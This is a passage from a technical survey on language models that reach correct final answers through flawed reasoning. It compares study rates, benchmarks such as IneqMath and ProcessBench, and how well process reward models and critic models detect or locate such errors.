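Mang and colleagues found this pattern in the 4-billion-parameter model they trained with outcome rewards. On AIME 2024, its pass@N kept rising as they drew more samples, while its verified pass@N levelled off at around 64 samples. With 1,024 samples, verified pass@N was 26.7%, and they report a gap of 31.2 points between the two measures.

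Mang and colleagues could not have people read that many solutions, so they used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. It had an F1 score of 0.90 against expert labels, where F1 combines the share of its flags that are right with the share of flawed solutions it catches. That is good for judging single solutions, but verified pass@N counts a problem as solved if the judge accepts any one of N solutions, so a single mistake can be enough to change the result. In the example above, if a judge misses one flawed positive in ten, each sample has a 0.2% chance of being flawed, right and accepted. If misses were independent, the chance of at least one such mistake over 1,024 samples would be 87%. Real misses are not independent, and the levelling-off that Mang and colleagues observed suggests that their judge consistently rejected most flawed solutions to the same problem. Even so, people should read the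 accepted solutions when a problem counts as solved because of only one or two samples.

### Newer models

The problem has not gone away in stronger models, although the newer studies are small or rely on models as judges. Mang and colleagues tested four leading models of 2025 on 32 questions and checked their right answers:

| Model | Right answers | Flawed | Flawed share | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
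| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 | 14% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 | 30% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 11 | 42% | 47% |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 48% | 41% |

GPT-5 and o4-mini are four problems apart when judged by answers alone, but 12 apart when only sound solutions count, 25 against 13. Mang and colleagues selected questions that their 4-billion-parameter model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, with flawed reasoning behind every correct answer. The answers to such questions are probably easier to reach than to justify, so the four leading models likely reached right answers through flawed reasoning more often than they would on an ordinary test. The comparison between models is more informative because all four faced the same questions, although o4-mini's terseness may have raised its count of flawed solutions.

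To study models as they would be at the start of reinforcement learning, Ding and colleagues sampled solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-1.7B to problems in DAPO-Math, a training set. According to their judge, Qwen3-32B, between 20% and 40% of the right answers were reached through flawed reasoning.

Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, reports higher rates of flawed reasoning, from 50% to 69% of right answers, for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On GSM8K, the only mathematics task of the three, the range is 44% to 63%. The other two tasks are science questions and questions that require facts from several documents. In one of the paper's examples, a model is asked for 15% of 80. It multiplies 80 by 0.2 instead of 0.15, but it also writes the product as 12 instead of 16, so the two mistakes cancel and the answer is right.

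Advani averaged step scores instead of using the usual rule that one bad step makes a solution flawed. Three language models gave each step 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if it was partly flawed and 0 if it was wrong, and a solution counted as flawed if its average was below 0.8. This makes the verdict depend on the solution's length. If the judges gave the four steps of the |x| example 1, 0, 1 and 1, the average would be 0.75 and the solution would count as flawed. If the model had added two correct but unnecessary steps, the average would be 0.83 and the solution would not count as flawed, despite containing the same error.

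Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, examined *reasoning traces*, the long working that a model writes before its answer. In their method, several models independently list the defects in a trace and grade each defect as neutral, minor, major or fatal. The method then combines the lists into one verdict. They used four open models to judge 1,920 traces from another open model, Nemotron 3 Super, which attempted each of the 30 AIME 2026 problems 64 times.

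| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Traces | 1,536 | 384 |
| Traces with at least one non-neutral defect | 505 (33%) | 372 (97%) |
| Defects per trace | 0.99 | 4.86 |
| Fatal defects per trace | 0.17 | 2.31 |

Right-answer traces average about one defect each, but most of the defects are in a third of the traces. The other two thirds have no defect above neutral. Nemotron's answer accuracy is 80%. Its verified accuracy is 54% if any non-neutral defect disqualifies a trace, and at least 66% if only fatal defects do, because an average of 0.17 fatal defects per right-answer trace means that at most 17% of those traces contain one.

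The jury's verdicts are clearly informative, since fatal defects were almost 14 times as common in traces with wrong answers as in those with right answers. But Wang, Singh and colleagues warn that the verdicts are judgements, not ground truth. The jury found no non-neutral defect in 12 of the wrong-answer traces, so it certainly misses some errors. False alarms are also hard to rule out. The traces average about 154 steps, and a jury that wrongly flagged just one sound step in a thousand would flag about 14% of entirely sound traces of that length.

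The best figures for leading models of 2026 come from physics. Yeadon and colleagues collected 154 right answers from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, of which 24 (16%) were flawed positives. Answer accuracy was 65%, and verified accuracy, which excludes flawed positives, was 55%. If only the two solutions with a substantive failure count as flawed, the flawed share falls to 1.3% and verified accuracy rises to 64%.

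### Benchmarks that grade both answers and reasoning

Some benchmarks include a check of the reasoning in the score. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) introduced IneqMath, whose test set has 200 new Olympiad-level problems written by International Mathematical Olympiad medallists. It turns inequalities, which normally require proof, into questions with short answers, either the best constant in an inequality or the relation that holds between two expressions.

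Such answers are often easier to find than to prove. For example, the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) holds for all positive a and b is 2. A model can try a = b = 1, get 2, and stop without proving that the inequality holds with C = 2 for all other values of a and b.

Sheng and colleagues therefore used one language model to check the answer and four more judges to look for faults in the reasoning: generalising from a few examples, gaps in the logic, unjustified decimal approximations, and miscalculations. A solution had to pass all five checks to count as correct. The table gives results for four of the 29 models they tested, with the flawed share calculated from the two accuracies.

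| Model | Answer accuracy | Verified accuracy | Flawed share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 92% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 87% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 76% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 43% |

Grok 3 mini has the highest answer accuracy of all 29 models, while o3 has the highest verified accuracy. A developer who needs a model for proofs would therefore choose the wrong one by comparing answer accuracy. Sheng and colleagues report the drop between Grok 3 mini's two scores as 65.5%, but that figure is in percentage points. The model lost 92% of its right answers when its reasoning was checked.

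Most failures involved missing justification. Of all the models' solutions, including those with wrong answers, 85% had a logical gap, 60% generalised from examples, and only 7% contained a miscalculation. Penalising gaps is fair because the prompt asked for rigorous steps, but counting only false statements would give much lower rates of flawed reasoning. The results also depend on how much the models could write. The table uses a limit of 10,000 tokens (word fragments). With a higher limit, o3's verified accuracy rose to about 31%, while o1's stayed at 8%.

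Human graders provide a check on rates this high. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 5,000 proofs graded by 13 judges who had taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of national selection. It includes solutions to 112 problems from MathArena, a collection of recent competition problems with short answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar answer accuracy on these problems. When a correct answer also needed a valid proof to count, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 8% of its accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%.

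o3 did best on IneqMath when judged by its reasoning, but was clearly the weakest of these three models on the MathArena problems. Several differences could explain the reversal, including the type of problem, the token limit and the judges. The share of a model's correct answers that rest on flawed reasoning on one benchmark therefore does not necessarily hold on another.

*IMProofBench (2025)* compares answer grading with proof grading on 45 research-level mathematics questions that have both a short-answer part and a proof. GPT-5.4 scored highest of the models tested on the short answers, at 75%. The correlation between answer scores and human grades for progress on the proof was 0.51, so answer scores explain only about a quarter of the variation in those grades. Because the graders gave partial credit on a scale from 0 to 3, this does not show what share of right answers came with flawed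 proofs. It does suggest that, even in research-level mathematics, right answers are a loose guide to the quality of the proof.

### Why the rates cannot be lined up

The table puts the main results side by side.

| Source | Who wrote the solutions | Problems | Who judged them | Flawed share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Open models of 2024 or earlier | Grade school to Olympiad | People | 3.5–52% |
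| Ding and colleagues | Three open models | DAPO-Math | One model | 20–40% |
| Mang and colleagues | Four leading models of 2025 | 32 chosen questions | People | 14–48% |
| Dekoninck and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 | Recent competitions | People | About 8% and 30% |
| Sheng and colleagues | The four models above | Inequalities | Five model judges | 43–92% |
| Advani | Three small models | Mathematics, science, general facts | Three models | 50–69% |
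| Wang, Singh and colleagues | Nemotron 3 Super | AIME 2026 | Four models | 33% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Three leading models of 2026 | Very hard physics | People and models | 16% |

The last two rows don't establish progress since 2024, because the models are only one of the things that changed. The clearest evidence is on GSM8K, where Zheng and colleagues found a rate of 3.5% and Advani found rates of 44% to 63%, even though both studies included Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Chance doesn't explain the difference, since the 7 flawed solutions in 200 behind the 3.5% figure are compatible with a true rate of roughly 2% to 7%. Most of the gap must therefore come from what the judges counted as flawed and how they judged it.

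**Selection of problems.** The rate depends on difficulty and on how researchers collect right answers, even when they don't choose problems for their flaws. When a model got a MathArena problem wrong, Dekoninck and colleagues retried it until the model produced a right answer. For example, a model might answer an easy problem correctly 90% of the time, with flawed reasoning in 5% of those answers, and a hard problem correctly 10% of the time, with flawed reasoning in half of them. In an ordinary sample with equal numbers of attempts at each problem, most of the right answers come from the easy one, and the flawed share is 9.5%. With retries until each problem has one right answer, the expected share is 27.5%. Both numbers can be useful, but only the one from the ordinary sample can go into the formula for verified accuracy without reweighting.

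A right answer is easier to reach by luck when there are few possibilities. *ReasoningFlow (2026)*, a study of how the steps in reasoning traces depend on one another, found that some models made errors that did not feed into the final answer much more often on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, than on AIME. The paper attributes this to the answer format, since a model can write down a molecule incorrectly and still pick the right option. Across the models studied, most errors played no part in deriving the final answer. A judge who reads the whole trace will therefore find many more errors than one who reads only a polished solution, even if the argument for the answer is equally good.

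Human judges miss errors and sometimes object to valid steps. When two judges graded the same proof for Dekoninck and colleagues, they agreed 90.4% of the time, which implies that each judge was wrong about 5% of the time if their mistakes were independent. Such mistakes distort the measured share of flawed solutions most when the true share is low. If judges wrongly reject 5% of sound solutions and wrongly accept 5% of flawed ones, a true share of 3.3% would appear as 8%, while a true share of 28% would appear as 30%. However, most disagreements in the corpus arose because one judge had overlooked an error, so the true share could equally be higher than reported.

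Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that the people and models that set their labels had access to the reference answers, which may have made subtle errors harder to notice in solutions that reached those answers. Their count of 24 could therefore be low.

The usual danger with model judges is that they flag too many solutions, as Ding and colleagues found. Suppose 10% of right answers are flawed, and a judge catches 90% of these but also flags 15% of the sound ones. It will flag 22.5% of all right answers, and most of those it flags will be sound. Several specialised judges can make this worse. If four judges each wrongly reject 5% of sound solutions, independently of one another, together they will reject about 19%. Sheng and colleagues' judges agreed well with human labels on most faults, but the one for miscalculations was right only 71% of the time on the development set.

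Wrong reference answers raise the measured share of correct answers reached through flawed reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions and judged the supplied answers to 16 of them to be incorrect or physically defective. They corrected these answers or dropped the questions, but a study that uses such answers unchecked will discard sound solutions as wrong and keep solutions that match the mistaken answer, nearly all of which must contain an error.

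Small samples make these rates uncertain. The 4 flawed solutions in 29 from GPT-5 are compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 31%, and the 12 in 25 from o4-mini with a rate of about 30% to 67%. These ranges apply only to questions chosen in the same way. Several solutions to one problem also provide less information than the same number of solutions to different problems, because the same pitfalls tend to affect all of them. The 1,920 traces from Nemotron, for example, cover only 30 problems. To allow for this in their own analysis of verifiers, Yeadon and colleagues calculated margins of error by resampling whole questions, keeping all three solutions to each question together.

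A developer who needs a rate for a particular model should therefore measure it on that model and on the problems it will be used for. Model judges can do most of the reading if people check a random sample of both the solutions they flag and the ones they accept. Suppose a judge reads 1,000 solutions with right answers, flags 300 and accepts 700. People then read 100 from each group and find that 70 of the flagged solutions and 5 of the accepted ones are flawed. The estimate is 300 × 0.70 + 700 × 0.05 = 245 flawed solutions, or 24.5%, compared with the judge's figure of 30%. Checking only the flagged solutions would give 21%, because it would omit the flawed solutions that the judge accepted.

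## Scoring a step verifier on solutions with correct answers

Once annotators have sorted a model's correct-answer solutions into sound solutions and flawed positives, a developer can run a verifier on both groups and count how many errors it misses in the flawed positives and how many sound solutions it rejects. Both counts are necessary, because a verifier that rejected every solution would never miss an error.

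### Turning step scores into a verdict

The annotators name one step as the first error, so the developer has to reduce a PRM's step scores to a single prediction. The usual method is to set a threshold and predict that the first step scoring below it is the first error. If no step scores below the threshold, the PRM has accepted the solution. Gan and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5. Critic models need no threshold because they output a step number.

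Suppose a PRM gives the four steps of the |x| example the scores 0.92, 0.62, 0.41 and 0.93. The first error is in step 1. The result depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | First step below it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | None | The PRM accepts the solution and misses the error |
| 0.50 | Step 2 | It flags the solution, but at a later step |
| 0.70 | Step 1 | It locates the first error |
| 0.95 | Step 0 | It flags the solution, but at a sound step |

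Raising the threshold can only move the predicted error to an earlier step or flag a solution that was previously accepted. The PRM therefore catches more flawed solutions and rejects more sound ones. The number of errors it locates exactly rises at first, then falls as sound steps before the error start to score below the threshold.

For two PRMs from the company Skywork, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on GSM8K and applied it to all four problem sets in ProcessBench. Choosing a separate threshold for MATH improved the results there only marginally. But only 7 of the 400 GSM8K solutions are flawed positives, so solutions with wrong answers had far more influence on the threshold. A developer who intends to use a verifier on solutions with correct answers should choose the threshold on such solutions and score the verifier on different ones.

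Four measures summarise the results:

- The *detection rate* is the share of flawed positives that the verifier flags at any step. It is also called recall.
- The *location rate* is the share of flawed positives in which it flags exactly the step that annotators marked as the first error.
- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound solutions that it flags.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged solutions that really are flawed.

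Papers often combine two of these measures into an F1 score, but not always the same two. In ProcessBench, F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of sound solutions accepted and the location rate on all erroneous solutions, including those with wrong answers. Ding and colleagues use the harmonic mean of precision and recall, calculated only on solutions with correct answers. A verifier that flagged every solution would get an F1 of 0% under the ProcessBench definition and 47% on Ding and colleagues' test. F1 scores under the two definitions therefore cannot be compared, even for the same verifier on the same solutions.

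### Locating errors in 521 flawed positives

Zhang and colleagues extracted the 521 flawed positives from ProcessBench and measured how often eleven PRMs located the first error. The table gives each PRM's percentage for each problem set, with the number of flawed positives in the set in brackets. The last column is calculated from the others and counts every solution equally.

| PRM | GSM8K (7) | MATH (94) | OlympiadBench (161) | Omni-MATH (259) | Plain average | All 521 |
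|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, Math-Shepherd labels | 0.0 | 9.6 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| RLHFlow-Deepseek-8B | 0.0 | 18.1 | 9.9 | 10.8 | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| RLHFlow-Mistral-8B | 14.3 | 13.8 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 11.4 | 10.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 14.3 | 12.8 | 13.7 | 14.7 | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 28.6 | 25.5 | 19.9 | 20.1 | 23.5 | 21.1 |
| Skywork-1.5B | 42.9 | 36.2 | 12.4 | 13.9 | 26.4 | 17.9 |
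| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 42.9 | 27.7 | 18.0 | 20.8 | 27.4 | 21.5 |
| Skywork-7B | 57.1 | 26.6 | 14.3 | 13.1 | 27.8 | 16.5 |
| Qwen 7B, PRM800K labels | 42.9 | 50.0 | 31.7 | 28.2 | 38.2 | 33.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 42.9 | 68.1 | 48.4 | 56.0 | 53.9 | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 28.6 | 76.6 | 62.7 | 64.5 | 58.1 | 65.6 |

The two PRMs marked "Qwen 7B" start from the same language model but have different training labels. One was trained on Math-Shepherd, a public dataset of Monte Carlo labels, and the other on PRM800K, whose labels come from people. The PRM trained on human labels located 174 errors, compared with 19 for the other. Zhang and colleagues trained the PRMs in the last two rows on steps for which Monte Carlo labels and a judge model agreed. No other PRM in the table located even half of the errors.

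The plain average gives the 7 solutions from GSM8K as much weight as the 259 from Omni-MATH. Skywork-7B located the error in 4 of those 7, which accounts for half of its 27.8% average. Its average is higher than those of both EurusPRM models, although it located fewer errors than either (86, against 110 and 112). The 72B model located only 2 of the 7 GSM8K errors, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 4% and 71%, and this lowers its average to 58.1%. Counting every solution equally raises the 72B model's average to 65.6% and widens its lead over the 7B model from 4 points to 10.

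Even the figures in the last column depend on the sources of the 521 flawed positives, half of which come from Omni-MATH. A developer should report each difficulty level separately and give the number of solutions behind each percentage. With 200 flawed positives at one level, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points.

A verifier can have a low location rate because it accepts too many solutions or because it flags the wrong steps. Its acceptance rate on sound solutions helps distinguish the two. On OlympiadBench, the Qwen 7B model with Math-Shepherd labels accepted 94% of sound solutions and located 4% of the errors in flawed positives, so it accepts nearly everything. RLHFlow-Mistral-8B located 7.5% of the errors but accepted only 43% of sound solutions, so it flags many solutions, but most of its flags don't locate an error. Erroneous Omni-MATH solutions average 8.6 steps,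 so flagging a random step in each would locate about 12% of the errors. Six of the eleven PRMs scored below 15% on Omni-MATH.

### Are right answers what defeats a verifier?

A verifier that misses errors in flawed positives may be relying on the correct final answer, or it may be bad at finding errors in general. Its results on wrong-answer solutions help distinguish these explanations. Zhang and colleagues do not report those results separately, but readers can calculate them by subtraction.

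Take Skywork-7B on MATH. The set has 594 erroneous solutions, of which 500 have wrong answers and 94 are flawed positives. The PRM located the error in 43.8% of the 594, or 260. It located 25 of the errors in flawed positives, which leaves 235 of the 500 in wrong-answer solutions, or 47%. The same calculation for other PRMs gives the following results on MATH:

| PRM | Errors located, wrong answers | Errors located, flawed positives | Sound solutions accepted |
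|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, Math-Shepherd labels | 20.6% | 9.6% | 96.6% |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 38.0% | 27.7% | 35.0% |
| Skywork-7B | 47.0% | 26.6% | 69.2% |
| Qwen 7B, PRM800K labels | 47.6% | 50.0% | 90.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 68.0% | 68.1% | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 73.8% | 76.6% | 88.2% |

(For the share of sound solutions that Skywork-7B accepted, Zhang and colleagues print 62.2%, but only the 69.2% that Zheng and colleagues give is consistent with the F1 score in both papers.)

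Skywork-7B and the Qwen model with human labels are equally good at locating errors when the final answer is wrong, but the Qwen model locates almost twice as many when the answer is right. Skywork-7B scores 20 points lower on solutions with right answers than on those with wrong answers. That drop is too large to be chance, since the margin of error on the difference is about 10 points. The 72B model scores slightly higher on flawed solutions with right answers than on those with wrong answers, but chance could easily produce a difference that small.

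This contrast is less clear on harder problems. On Omni-MATH, Skywork-7B located 14.4% of the errors in wrong-answer solutions and 13.1% in flawed positives, while Math-Shepherd-7B located 14.0% and 14.7%. Each model's two rates are close only because it finds few errors in either kind of solution. The 72B model still does well on both, at 65.0% and 64.5%. On OlympiadBench it does a little worse on flawed positives, at 62.7% against 69.6%, but the sample is too small to be sure the difference is real.

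Pooling the four problem sets exaggerates the difference between wrong-answer solutions and flawed positives. The 72B model located 70.8% of the errors in wrong-answer solutions and 65.6% of those in flawed positives, a gap of about 5 points. But half of the flawed positives come from Omni-MATH, compared with fewer than a third of the wrong-answer solutions. If the wrong-answer solutions had the same mix of problem sets as the flawed positives, the first figure would be 68.2%, and the gap would shrink by about half.

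PRMs and critic models can "follow the answer" in different ways. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a PRM scores a step from the problem and the steps up to that point, so it has not seen the final answer when it scores an early error. It can still learn to predict whether the solution will reach the right answer, and it would then give a good score to an error that turns out to be harmless. A critic model reads the whole solution, so the answer itself can sway its judgment.

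The comparison does not prove this, because the two groups of solutions may contain different errors. For example, an error that leaves the answer intact is more likely to be a missing justification, and Skywork-7B might be poor at noticing those for unrelated reasons. The results for the Qwen model with human labels at least show that the errors in the MATH flawed positives are not harder for every verifier. A cleaner test for critics would keep the flawed step and change only what follows, so that the same error leads to a right answer in one version and a wrong answer in the other. A PRM would give the flawed step the same score in both versions.

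Across ProcessBench, 77% of the erroneous solutions have wrong answers, so the pooled score for locating errors mostly measures performance on those solutions. On MATH, Skywork-7B and the Qwen model with human labels are only 4 points apart on that score, at 43.8% and 48.0%, but 23 points apart on flawed positives. Zhang and colleagues also tested an outcome reward model on ProcessBench by giving it progressively longer portions of each solution, adding one step at a time. Its average F1 was 38.9%, higher than that of seven of the eleven PRMs. A respectable pooled score is therefore weak evidence that a verifier will notice an error in a solution with a correct answer. Pooled scores are still the convention, and Xie and colleagues, Gan and colleagues and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) all use them for their ProcessBench results.

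ProcessBench records whether each final answer is correct, so anyone with the individual predictions can split the score by answer correctness in minutes. A reader with only the published tables needs the location rate on flawed positives to split the score by subtraction, and few papers report that rate.

### Flagging a solution is easier than finding its error

A developer who wants to keep flawed solutions out of a dataset may not care which step is wrong, as long as the verifier rejects them. Ding and colleagues built *FlawedPositiveBench* to test how well verifiers do this. It contains all 1,700 ProcessBench solutions with correct answers, of which 521 are flawed and 1,179 are sound. A verifier gets credit for flagging a flawed solution at any step. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

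| Verifier | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 76.6% | 83.5% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 74.3% | 91.0% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct (critic) | 58.0% | 43.8% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (critic) | 50.0% | 66.2% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct (critic) | 69.4% | 97.9% | 19% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning (critic) | 89.2% | 84.3% | 4% |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning (critic) | 85.1% | 90.8% | 7% |
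| FAPO-GenRM-4B (critic trained for this task) | 87.5% | 91.4% | 6% |

These numbers are much higher than the location rates for the same solutions. The 72B PRM flagged 474 of the 521 flawed positives but located the first error in only 342. In the other 132, more than a quarter of its correct rejections, it flagged a different step. The 7B PRM flagged 435 and located the first error in 290, so a third of its correct rejections were for the wrong step. The two papers appear to describe the same predictions, at least for the 72B model, because its precision and recall imply 164 false alarms and the results of Zhang and colleagues imply the same number.

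The 72B model flagged 14% of sound solutions, but it flagged 132 (74%) of the 179 flawed positives where it failed to locate the first error, so those rejections are not just random alarms. Something in these solutions lowered its scores, perhaps a second error or a later step that depends on the first error. Some of the steps it chose may be defensible, since the annotators often disagreed about which step was the first error.

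A flag on the wrong step doesn't matter for filtering, which needs only the verdict, but it does harm if a person has to act on the criticism or if a training method rewards the steps before the error and penalises the rest. Scoring the location also avoids giving credit for luck, since a verifier that flags solutions for irrelevant reasons will reject some flawed ones by accident.

The most recent models also sometimes reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tested verifiers on model-written proofs for advanced mathematics problems. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs but gave a correct explanation for only 55.1%, so about a quarter of its correct rejections rested on a bad reason. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 49.0% to 39.1% when its explanation also had to be correct. Neither model's score on valid proofs changed.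 Proofs have no final answer, so these results don't measure how verifiers handle flawed solutions with correct answers, but they do show that scoring only the verdict overstates the ability of even strong verifiers.

The comparison between PRMs and critics in FlawedPositiveBench is not quite fair. The critics' prompts include the reference answer, while a PRM receives only the problem and the solution. The reference answer shows that the final answer is correct, which could help a critic check the working or make it check less thoroughly. Critics may perform differently without a reference answer, so a developer should test a critic with the prompt it will receive in deployment.

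Reasoning before the verdict seems to help mainly by preventing false alarms. Qwen3-4B-Instruct caught almost every flawed positive, but it also flagged 19% of the sound solutions. The reasoning version caught fewer flawed positives but flagged only about 4% of the sound solutions. The paper reports an F1 of 82.0% for the reasoning version, no better than the 72B PRM, but the version's precision and recall imply an F1 of 86.7%, close to the 87.8% of the much larger Qwen3-32B. At the low end of the table, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct had an F1 of 49.9%, compared with 47% for a verifier that flagged every solution.

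### Precision when flawed solutions are rare

About 31% of the solutions in FlawedPositiveBench are flawed. In use, the share can be much lower, and precision then falls even if the verifier is no worse. Let *p* be the share of right answers that are flawed, *r* the recall and *a* the false-alarm rate. Then

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)a)

For the 72B PRM, r is 0.91 and a is 0.139. Suppose a developer runs it on 1,000 solutions with correct answers, 50 of which have flawed reasoning. It flags about 46 of the 50 flawed solutions, but also about 132 of the 950 sound ones. Only 26% of the flagged solutions are flawed, compared with 74% on the benchmark. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of flawed solutions and other verifiers.

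| Share of right answers that are flawed | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Qwen3-32B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% (the benchmark) | 77% | 74% | 85% |
| 16% | 58% | 55% | 71% |
| 5% | 28% | 26% | 40% |
| 1% | 7% | 6% | 12% |

When flawed solutions are rare, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the recall. On the benchmark, Qwen3-32B has almost the same recall as the 72B PRM and half its false-alarm rate. If 5% of solutions are flawed, a reviewer has to read between two and three flagged solutions to find each flawed one with Qwen3-32B, compared with about four with the 72B PRM. To reach 90% precision at that share with its present recall, the 72B PRM would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%, roughly 1/26 of its current rate.

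The calculation assumes that recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same as the share of flawed solutions changes. This is reasonable if the policy gets better at the same problems, but not if the problems get easier. The 72B PRM flagged 21% of the sound solutions on Omni-MATH, 18% on OlympiadBench, 12% on MATH and 2% on GSM8K. Only 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions with right answers were flawed, and the formula with the overall rates predicts a precision of about 19%. The actual precision was between 33% and 64%, based on 4 false alarms and between 2 and 7 correct flags.

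*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that false alarms are more common on hard problems. It used a panel of three leading models to detect solutions that guess or search for an answer without deriving it. On hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the panel flagged 17% of the solutions that experts considered clean. On easy problems, it flagged 2.2% of all 603 solutions, so its false-alarm rate there was at most about 2.2%. To estimate a verifier's precision in use, a developer should therefore measure its false-alarm rate on sound solutions to problems as hard as those it will be used on, and combine that rate with the share of flawed solutions on the same problems.

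If annotators overlook an error that the verifier finds, the detection is scored as a false alarm. If 5% of the solutions are actually flawed, overlooking flaws in just 1% of all the solutions would hide a fifth of the flawed positives. It is worth asking annotators to reread a sample of the apparent false alarms before counting them as verifier errors.

### Results from newer tests

The errors in ProcessBench, whose solutions date from 2024 or earlier, may be easier to find than those of current models. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had people label the steps of solutions that leading models wrote for recent, open-ended mathematics problems. The 72B PRM's F1 for identifying the first error was 37.3% on these solutions, compared with 78.3% on ProcessBench. That result covers all errors, with no separate score for solutions with correct answers, but it suggests that the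 65.6% location rate above is probably too high for today's solutions. In 2026, Gan and colleagues still found Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, the series that includes the 72B and 7B models, the strongest overall on ProcessBench among the PRMs they compared.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, scored verifiers separately on flawed positives. Their benchmark has about 2,530 solutions to college-level questions in mathematics and the sciences, and 18 experts labelled both the answers and the derivations. In one example in the paper, a solution finds the area of a circle of radius 2 with the formula for the circumference, 2πr, and gets 4π, which is also the area. The table gives the share of flawed positives that each verifier rejected.

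| Verifier | Flawed positives rejected |
|---|---|
| CompassVerifier | 4.7% |
| Tencent-Qwen-7B-RLVR | 8.9% |
| SCI-Verifier | 9.1% |
| xVerify-9B-C | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.9% |

The first four are specialised models built mainly to compare final answers, and Wang, Guo and colleagues ran them as their developers intended. The models' low scores confirm that they work as designed and that a developer should not expect them to check the derivation. The other four are general models, which were prompted to judge the derivation and the result separately.

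The absolute numbers for the general models are harder to interpret. Wang, Guo and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B judge every candidate solution eight times and kept only those on which its verdicts disagreed. This removed every flawed positive that the model always rejected or always accepted. Its score of 45.9% comes largely from this selection and does not measure how often it catches flawed positives in general. The selection probably makes the benchmark harder for similar models too. Qwen3-4B rejected 22% of the flawed positives here and 84% of those in FlawedPositiveBench when it reasoned first, although the two studies also used different prompts and subjects.

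PRIME's overall score also hides the problem. Calculating from the percentages in the table gives 429 flawed positives, about 17% of the benchmark. A perfect answer checker that ignored the derivations would be wrong only on these and would score 83% overall. GPT-OSS-120B scored lower, at 81.6%, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only modestly higher, at 88.6%.

Leading critic models of 2026 also miss many shortcut solutions, if the panel used by Ren and colleagues is representative. The panel took a majority vote of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, with no model voting on its own solutions. It missed 40 of the 103 solutions that experts had labeled as shortcuts, or 39%. Recall was 76% in mathematics, 58% in physics and 44% in chemistry.

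A shortcut can be logically valid, however, and the sample was not restricted to correct answers. In one case, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root to estimate their size, tested nearby numbers and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it bypasses the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so a matching product proves the answer, and a step verifier should accept the solution. Some of the panel's misses may be disagreements of this kind. Only one expert labelled each solution, so the study provides no measure of how often two experts would have agreed.

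*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) compared how reasoning models judge flawed reasoning that leads to correct and incorrect answers. When the answer was correct, the models often solved the problem themselves, confirmed the answer, and then endorsed or excused the flawed steps. This behavior disappeared when the answer was incorrect.

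## Finding out why a verifier misses these errors, and retraining it

Two verifiers that detect flawed positives at the same low rate may need different repairs. One may have been trained on labels that marked such errors as correct, while the other may accept an error because it has the right answer when judging. The evidence suggests four causes: training labels derived from final answers, tests that favour attention to the answer, too few wrong steps in the training data, and access to the right answer during judging. These often occur together, so a developer should check for each before choosing a remedy.

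### Labels that come from final answers

Monte Carlo labels come in two forms. Zhang and colleagues had a model write eight continuations from each step of a solution. A *hard label* marks the step correct if at least one continuation reaches the reference answer. A *soft label* is the share of continuations that reach it, so six successes out of eight give 0.75.

In the |x| example, neither hard nor soft labels reveal the sign error. A model continuing from 3x = −15 will normally divide by 3, get x = −5 and answer |x| = 5. If it corrects the sign, it gets x = 5 and gives the same answer. All eight continuations succeed, so step 1 gets a hard label of "correct" and a soft label of 1, as a sound step would. Sampling 800 continuations instead of eight would not change the labels.

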